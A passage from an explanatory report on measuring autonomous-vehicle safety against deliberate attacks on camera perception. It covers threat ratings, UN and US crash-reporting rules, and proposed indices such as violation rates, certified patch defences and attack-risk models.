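The team then applied HARA and TARA side by side to a camera-based perception module, using the same system description for both so that engineers could compare the hazards with the threats. They kept the two results separate, although others have proposed merging such results into a joint safety and security index.

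For the HARA, they identified one hazard per weakness. The hazard for robustness is that crafted inputs cause a crash or a missed detection. They rated its controllability C3, because vehicles at automation level 4 and above have no driver to fall back on. For the TARA, they rated nine threats:

| Weakness | Threat | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium | High |
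| Robustness | A crafted object corrupts the sensor data | Medium | High |
| Robustness | Someone plants manipulated images in the training data | High | High |
| Generalization | An unfamiliar object makes the network fail | Medium | High |
| Generalization | Unfamiliar data cause a missed detection | Medium | High |
| Explainability | A manipulated input causes an error that nobody can trace | Medium | Medium |
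| Plausibility | An object that makes no sense causes a wrong manoeuvre | Low | Medium |
| Efficiency | Fast-changing scenes slow perception down | Medium | Medium |
| Efficiency | Late output affects planning | Low | Low |

Robustness and generalization account for all five high risks. The study recommends measures such as adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked images, and detection of unfamiliar inputs. For late output, it recommends accepting the risk and monitoring it.

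The three researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts, which they acknowledge is the study's main limitation. Some of their reasons are debatable. They rate the feasibility of presenting an unfamiliar object as medium because such inputs are rare. Rarity makes accidents less likely, but it doesn't stop an attacker from putting such an object on the road. They also rate false obstacles C2 because a driver may be able to regain control, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so. A C3 rating would raise the hazard by one ASIL, unless it is already at the highest level.

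Planting manipulated images in the training data gets the highest feasibility rating, and the table of ratings describes it as easy. Yet the study leaves out the training pipeline on the grounds that the five weaknesses it considers don't directly affect it. The attack's difficulty would depend on where a company gets its data and how it checks them, and the study doesn't examine either.

It also leaves out lidar, radar and sensor fusion, except as a possible defence. It assumes a modular pipeline, so the ratings don't cover end-to-end systems, and it doesn't measure how far an error spreads through the vehicle's systems. Since tracking and map data can make up for a missed sign, the ratings are more useful for deciding what to test first than for estimating danger on the road.

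### UN rules

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity outside the United States is UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Before an authority approves a vehicle type, the manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks for that type. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, an authority uploads information about a first approval at least 14 days before granting it so that other authorities can comment.

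The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Laser pulses aimed at a lidar fit that description. An altered stop sign fits less well, because the camera records it correctly and only the software misreads it. Manufacturers must report to the authority at least once a year on what their monitoring has found, including new cyberattacks. A crash caused by an attack on perception would appear in that report only if the manufacturer discovered the attack and classed it as a cyberattack.

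Broader rules are coming. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China.

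As of early December 2026, neither text automatically binds manufacturers. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so it can't enter into force before about 30 January 2027. Each country must put the global technical regulation through its own lawmaking process. A country that decides it can't adopt the text must give the UN forum its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

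The rules don't set a maximum crash rate. UN session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe them as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reporting from the road than on strict tests with pass marks. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm summary by Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026). This standard is stricter than the average driver used in the crash studies, but harder to turn into a number.

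Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres, driving outside the permitted conditions, unauthorised modifications and cybersecurity incidents among the events that manufacturers must report. A crash at an altered stop sign would count as a collision whatever the cause, and could also count as a cybersecurity incident if the manufacturer recognised the attack. An emergency stop for a phantom object could be reportable even without a collision. If an attack sent a car to the wrong address without causing a crash or hard braking, it would probably go unreported unless someone discovered it. The vehicle must also store data about its driving, which would help investigators look for an attack.

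### US crash reporting

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) does require crash reports if the automated system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. This version took effect on 16 June 2025, and the reporting duty runs until April 2028.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The definition applies regardless of cause or intent. If the robotaxi misses an altered stop sign and hits the cyclist, the operator must report the crash within five days, just as it would if the camera had failed.

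For a robotaxi that brakes for a phantom, the duty to report depends on what happens next:

- If nothing is hit, there is no crash to report.
- If the car behind bumps into the robotaxi, nobody is hurt and the damage is under $1,000, the operator normally doesn't have to report it. Earlier versions of the order covered all such crashes.
- If the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the operator must include the crash in its monthly reports.
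- If someone goes to hospital, an airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing, the report is due within five days.
- If the car behind swerves and hits something else, the crash still counts as long as the robotaxi's braking contributed to it, or allegedly did.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out this last case.

However, reporting the crash doesn't necessarily reveal the attack. The published data include the road surface, the object hit, any police investigation and a written narrative. The narrative is the most natural place to mention a suspected attack, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential, and an operator can't mention an attack it doesn't know about.

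Crash reports to NHTSA don't provide a crash rate, because companies don't have to state their mileage or fleet size, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (NHTSA, 2026) gives a total of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems from June to December 2025, but the total doesn't separate attacks from other causes.

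NHTSA collects the reports to find safety defects. By July 2026, its dealings with companies under the current version had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a security weakness after researchers took control of a Jeep remotely. That precedent could weaken a manufacturer's argument that a vandal caused a crash and that the vehicle had no defect. NHTSA can also investigate incidents without a crash, so a series of phantom stops could lead to an investigation even if no operator had to report them.

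| Rule | Crash at an altered stop sign | Phantom stop without contact | Where the attack could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Only if the manufacturer identifies an attack | Only if the manufacturer identifies an attack | Yearly report on cyberattacks |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Yes, as a collision | Probably, as an emergency manoeuvre | Cybersecurity incident |
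| US crash reporting order | Yes, as a crash | No | Written narrative |

Both sets of rules may change. A UN working group plans to discuss reporting from the road in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, NHTSA is preparing to make the reporting order a permanent regulation, and in March 2026 it began work on performance requirements for automated driving. The entry published by OMB, the White House budget office, describes objective, repeatable tests of driving skills and metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". It doesn't mention attacks, so it is unclear whether the tests will include deceived sensors or altered signs.

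## Can an index be built that covers attackers?

Researchers have proposed several measures that go further than crash reports and security ratings. All of them face the same mathematical problem.

### Averages and attackers

A crash rate is an average over everything a vehicle meets in ordinary driving:

*crash rate = Σ P(s) × c(s)*

Here *P(s)* is how often situation *s* occurs per mile, and *c(s)* is the probability that the vehicle crashes in it. A very rare situation adds almost nothing to the crash rate, however badly the vehicle handles it. Suppose a pattern of dirt on a stop sign turns up once in a billion miles and causes a crash every time. It adds 0.001 crashes per million miles, which is negligible compared with Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes.

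An attacker doesn't have to wait a billion miles. They can paint the pattern on a sign, and they can choose whichever situation within their reach the vehicle handles worst. The relevant quantity is then

*max c(s), over all situations s that the attacker can create*

In the example this is 1, and a good average does nothing to lower it.

Attackers can also look for a new weakness when the developer fixes one, so a fair test of a defence uses attacks designed by someone who knows about it. The consistency check on moving objects, for instance, lost 20 percentage points of accuracy once attackers took it into account.

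A successful attack is also easy to repeat because the cars in a fleet run the same software, whereas human drivers differ. If an altered sign makes a car fail to stop in 10 per cent of passes and 50 cars pass it in a day, the expected number of violations is five. If the passes are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 99.5 per cent. In practice the failures would probably cluster, with none on some days and dozens on others, depending on the light.

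### Attempts, success and harm

The risk from one kind of attack is the product of three factors:

*attack risk = λ × p × h*

where *λ* is the number of attempts per mile, *p* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm from a success. The total risk is the sum over all kinds of attack.

| Factor | Possible source of data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (*λ*) | Attacks detected on the road | Failed and undetected attempts; future attackers |
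| Success (*p*) | Closed-loop tests | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |
| Harm (*h*) | Simulated crashes and injury statistics | Attackers can choose the place and moment |

Testers can measure *p* before anyone attacks, at least for the attacks they try. They can partly estimate *h* from physics and crash statistics, which link impact speed to injury, but an attacker can raise the harm by waiting until a cyclist is crossing. No laboratory test measures *λ*, which depends on people's motives and may rise with *p*, since news of a successful attack can attract imitators.

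Some scoring schemes, like the security standard's feasibility ratings, omit frequency. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Deceptive visual input averages 3.8, compared with 3 for imitating a sensor.

A clean record doesn't reveal *λ* either. Suppose attacks caused none of the crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of attack-caused crashes was at most 1.1 per 100 million miles. That limit applies only to the frequency of attempted attacks during those miles. If attempts became a thousand times as common, the same record would be compatible with up to 1.1 attack-caused crashes per 100,000 miles.

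We can infer something about *p*, the chance that an attempt causes a crash, from the record only if we know the number of attempts. If nobody tried, *p* could be as high as 100 per cent.

### Why reweighted simulation doesn't help

Importance sampling weights each simulated crash by *P/q*, its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulator. A traffic model built from ordinary driving gives an altered stop sign a probability of zero. The sign never appears in a simulator that follows that model, and if a tester adds it anyway, every crash it causes gets a weight of zero.

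Suppose a tester puts the sign into half of 1,000 simulated approaches and the vehicle crashes in 400 of those 500. The test has measured only the crash rate when the sign is present, which is 0.8. The estimated overall crash rate is still zero unless the tester supplies a value for *P*, the unknown frequency of attacks. A guess of one in a million approaches gives 0.8 crashes per million, and a guess of one in a billion gives 0.8 per billion.

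### Violation rates for a stated threat model

The simplest proposal is to publish the share of runs in which an attack makes the vehicle hit something or break a traffic rule, here 0.8, without estimating how often attacks occur. This index needs to come with the threat model and the test conditions, including speed, braking and sensors.

*Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) lists four things that published attacks may require: the model's internal parameters, its output, direct access to its input, and a physical object in the right place. A report could state which of these the attacker had. A 50 per cent violation rate is more worrying if the attacker needed only a printed sign than if they first had to break into the car's computer.

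A measured rate shows what the tested attacks achieved, and a better attack may exist, as Wang and colleagues' redesigned stop signs showed.

Rates from different studies are comparable only if the roads, vehicles and rules for counting are the same. In *PASS* (2022), Hu, Shen and colleagues reviewed 23 attacks on camera-based detection and found that 87 per cent of the papers had tested only the detection component. They built an open simulation platform to make whole-vehicle tests easier. Researchers can plug in an attack, a defence or a different driving system, and the platform calculates collisions, lane departures, traffic violations and delays the same way for everyone. The first version had 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 with traffic lights.

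More than 100 teams took part in two hacking contests on the platform. In one task, they had to design a patch for the side of a truck so that a simulated car would drive into it. One patch fooled the detector more than 60 per cent of the time, but the car didn't crash because the tracker kept following the truck when the detector missed it. A few other patches did cause collisions. A contest like this is closer to a real attack than a test against a fixed list of old attacks, because the teams compete to beat the system being tested. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios can't cover everything that happens on real roads, and the platform had only a few driving systems to attack.

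### Mixing attacks with bad weather

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a framework that combines attacks with natural disturbances, such as fog and motion blur, and with dangerous traffic. It covers both component scores and driving results, such as route completion and collisions. They compared eight existing platforms and found that none included natural disturbances.

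Their detector tests show why a benchmark needs harmless comparisons next to the attacks. They put patches on a simulated car in CARLA and measured how well the YOLOv5 detector found it:

| Test map | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town04 | AP 99.8 | AP 24.3 | AP 16.5 |
| Town03 | AP 99.1 | AP 58.2 | AP 37.2 |

On the first map, a patch with a random pattern accounted for 75 of the 83 points lost. Most of the loss there came from the patch covering part of the car or looking unfamiliar, and little came from the attacker's skill. A random patch caused a much smaller loss on the second map, although the two tests did not use identical patches. A single benchmark score could therefore depend heavily on the choice of map.

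Averaging over categories can again hide a weakness to attacks. If a vehicle scores 95 per cent in nine categories and 20 per cent under attack, its average is 87.5 per cent. Publishing the worst category next to the average would reveal the weakness. Vulnerability can also differ widely between sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar. Even moderate changes to the camera images severely reduced accuracy, while changes to the radar data had less effect, partly because the systems relied mainly on the camera. An average over both kinds of change would understate the camera weakness.

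Separate categories also miss combinations. An attacker can, for example, wait until a low sun causes glare. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes tests of altered stop signs in severe glare, fog and poor light. The criterion is whether the perception system recognises the sign reliably while the vehicle still has room to stop, and the system failed to do so when the sign was altered and the glare was severe.

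### How small a change is dangerous?

Violation rates give little information about safety margins, since two cars may both avoid every collision in a test, one comfortably and the other by luck. In *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars*, Cai Huang and Kurniawati (2021) proposed measuring the smallest change that turns a safe scene into a dangerous one. NCAP is the programme behind the crash-test ratings of new cars.

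Calculating the index called Safe–Kamikaze Distance starts with a path on which a pedestrian crosses safely in front of the car. A planning program then searches for the nearest path on which the two collide. The distance between the paths is the largest gap that remains when their points are matched in order as closely as possible. The index is the average of this distance over many pairs of paths.

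In simulation, as the researchers made a simple controller brake earlier, the index rose and collisions fell. They also tested a machine-learning controller on two sets of pedestrian paths, and it had no collisions on either. Its index was 2.31 (presumably in metres) for computer-generated paths and 5.70 for paths taken from real pedestrians. The index can therefore distinguish between situations even when neither has any collisions. A full assessment takes less than 25 minutes on a desktop computer, so developers could repeat it after every software update.

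Cai Huang and Kurniawati also proved a limit on small changes. If *δ* is the index and *V* the variance of the distances, then

*P(distance ≤ η) ≤ (V + 2ηδ) / (V + δ²)*

for any *η* smaller than *δ*. The limit is loose. The published confidence intervals imply a variance of about 0.8 for the computer-generated paths. For those paths, the formula guarantees only that no more than about half have a collision path within 0.5 m.

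The index is also an average, but an attacker needs only one weak spot. If four safe paths are 6 m from the nearest collision and a fifth is 0.2 m away, the average is still 4.8 m. The method also changes the pedestrian's movements without deceiving a sensor, so it tests the car against adversarial traffic rather than attacks on perception. One could apply the same idea to perception by searching for the smallest sticker that makes a car run a stop sign, but the search couldn't rule out a dangerous sticker smaller than the one it found.

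### Certified bounds on signs

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within stated limits changes a result. This makes it the only proposal here that deals directly with the attacker's freedom to choose the worst case.

In November 2026, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, improved such a guarantee for German traffic signs. The attacker may put one square patch, covering 2.4 per cent of the image, anywhere and with any pattern. The defence, an existing method called PatchCleanser, works by covering parts of the image:

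1. It uses 36 square masks, arranged so that at least one of them completely hides the patch, wherever it is.
2. To certify a test image, it checks the classifier's answer with every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all.
3. If all 666 answers are correct, no permitted patch can change the final answer. The mask that hides the patch always leads to the correct label, and adding it to any other mask exposes a wrong one.

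The masks are larger than the patch and can hide the digits on a speed limit sign, after which 30, 50 and 80 look alike. With a small, normally trained network, the method couldn't certify a single one of 651 speed-limit images. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on masked signs, with extra masks over the centre. These are the results for their larger network, with the defence active:

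| Share of 2,000 test images | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Correct with the tested patches | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified against any permitted patch | 4.8% | 60.0% |

The last two rows give a lower and an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible patch. No attacker within the limits can push accuracy on these images below 60.0 per cent, and the tested patches pushed it down to 85.7 per cent. The researchers designed those patches against the classifier without its defence, so a better-informed attacker could probably lower accuracy further.

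The guarantee covers a single digital patch and a classifier that already has a picture of the sign. It doesn't cover two patches, a slightly larger patch, or an attack that stops the detector from finding the sign. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies detection instead. It aims to prove that a system combining camera and lidar still finds the vehicle ahead, in roughly the right place, under any rotation or shift within a set range. Its main task assumes there is a vehicle to find, so it offers no protection against phantoms.

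### Certified bounds on driving

Proving that a label is correct verifies only one component. To prove something about driving, a verifier has to follow the loop from the car's position to the camera image, the braking command, and the car's new position. The camera is the difficult step because no formula turns a car's position into an image, so researchers replace it with a small neural network that generates the images.

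In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for a braking system in CARLA. The system has to stop reasonably close behind the car ahead without hitting it. Their network generates exactly one image for each position and speed, which keeps the calculation manageable but leaves out changes in lighting.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) represents conditions such as lighting as physical quantities, each with a permitted range. A proof then covers every value in the range, even if the conditions change at each time step. It would therefore hold against an attacker who controlled the lighting, as long as the lighting stayed within its range.

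Researchers divided the possible starting states of an emergency braking system into cells. Their method resolved more than 80 per cent of the states in the colour version of the test, for which nobody had reported results before. "Resolved" includes cells in which the method found a collision, so this doesn't mean the car is safe in 80 per cent of cases.

The proofs apply to the generated images, and to real camera images only to the extent that the generator reproduces them accurately. They do not cover a sticker on the car ahead unless the researchers include it in the range of permitted images. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, similarly criticize earlier guarantees for relying on rigid assumptions about the size or distribution of perception errors.

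A certificate can also mislead people who rely on it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate for a single input shows only that small changes to that input won't alter the classifier's current answer. If someone has already made the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, that wrong answer can be certified too. Testers know the correct labels for their images, so they can count only the certified answers that are right. A car on the road has no correct label to check against, so it can't use a certificate to detect an attack.

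### Security and resilience of lane keeping

Engineers have also proposed attack indices for lane-keeping systems, based on how falsified signals affect the car's movement. One version divides the tracking error, passenger discomfort and instability by their permitted maximum values and multiplies the results:

*security index = (T / T<sub>max</sub>) × (C / C<sub>max</sub>) × (S / S<sub>max</sub>)*

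Higher values mean more damage. Multiplying the three factors is a mistake, because one low factor can hide a dangerous one. If an attack makes the car drift to twice the permitted tracking error, but so smoothly that the other two factors stay at 0.1, the index is 0.02. A car at 30 per cent of all three limits gets a higher index, 0.027, even though it is well within every limit. Using the largest factor as the index would avoid this.

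A companion resilience index averages how long the three quantities take to return to normal after the attack ends. It is useful for brief interference with a sensor, less useful for an altered object that stays in place, and of no use once the car has crashed.

### Joining hazards and attacks in one model

An estimate of harm per hour requires all three factors, including the frequency of attempts. *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) models road hazards and attacks as random events. The vehicle normally overlooks 5 per cent of hazards, and a separate safety monitor is supposed to prevent a crash. A successful attack makes perception or the monitor less reliable.

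| Effect of a successful attack | Accident probability after 100 hours |
|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.4% |
| Perception overlooks ten times as many hazards | 0.4% |
| Monitor fails ten times as often for detected hazards | 14% |
| All five modelled effects together | Over 90% |

The last row is the most useful result. Weaknesses that hardly matter alone can be disastrous together, so adding up their separate effects would badly underestimate the risk. The second row is less convincing because overlooked hazards in the model usually disappear within seconds, and an attacker would choose one that lasts longer.

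The model's probabilities depend on two assumed values, one attempted attack every ten hours and a success rate of 50 per cent. Kosari and colleagues state that neither has an empirical basis. With these values, an attack is almost certain to succeed within 100 hours. With one attempt every 10,000 hours, the chance of a success in that time falls to 0.5 per cent, and the accident probability in the last row drops from over 90 per cent to below 1 per cent. The model is therefore better for deciding which parts to protect than for predicting accidents.

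### What is the right baseline?

Even a good estimate of attack risk needs something to compare it with. Marchiori and colleagues asked whether automated vehicles under attack can still outperform human drivers. They rated five levels of automation on ease of attack, response time, recovery time and adaptability. In their view, more automation makes a vehicle easier to disrupt but may help it recover and adapt. They took no measurements and left a practical test to future work. They also expect secrecy about a car's software to stop many attacks, but Sahu and colleagues severely disrupted two simulated driving agents without knowing anything about the agents.

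A fair experiment would compare how much harm the same attacker could cause, with the same effort, by targeting human drivers and by targeting automated vehicles. Showing both the same altered sign isn't enough, because an attacker picks a method to suit the target. A pattern designed to fool a neural network may not bother a person. If someone removes a stop sign, a person may drive past without stopping, while a robotaxi that has the sign on its map could still stop.

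Until someone runs that experiment, we can estimate how many attacks would cancel the safety advantage of autonomous vehicles. Waymo's vehicles have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark, so attacks would have to cause 3.1 extra injury crashes per million miles. If one attempt in ten succeeds and one success in ten causes an injury crash, that would take 310 attempts per million miles. Waymo has reported driving 4 million miles a week, which brings the total to more than 1,200 attempts a week. If every attempt caused an injury crash, about 12 a week would be enough.

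The frequency is unknown, so this calculation gives a threshold instead, and people can judge whether it is plausible. But the calculation covers only the total, and a dozen deliberate crashes in one city on one evening would be alarming even if the yearly average still favoured the robotaxis.

### Would developers tune their cars to the index?

Developers would probably tune their software to an index if sales or permits depended on it. Whether this does harm depends on the index. If the test uses a fixed list of altered signs, a developer can train the software on those signs and leave it vulnerable to others. Tuning is less of a problem with a certificate. Saxena and colleagues deliberately trained their classifier on the masks used to certify it, and the guarantee still covers every pattern that a patch of the permitted size could have. However, developers might concentrate on patches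 of exactly that size and neglect other attacks.

Publication also helps attackers. A table of violation rates by car model would show them which car to target, and a detailed threat model would show them which attacks nobody has tested. Cullen and colleagues warn that access to a system's certificates can guide an attacker towards its weak points, and they recommend restricting that access to trusted people. But keeping everything secret would leave the public dependent on the manufacturer's word.

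Independent testers could publish the threat model and overall results, keep the attack patterns confidential, and add new attacks each year. If they also kept some of the old attacks, scores from different years would remain comparable. Improvement on only the old attacks would suggest that a car had been tuned to the test.
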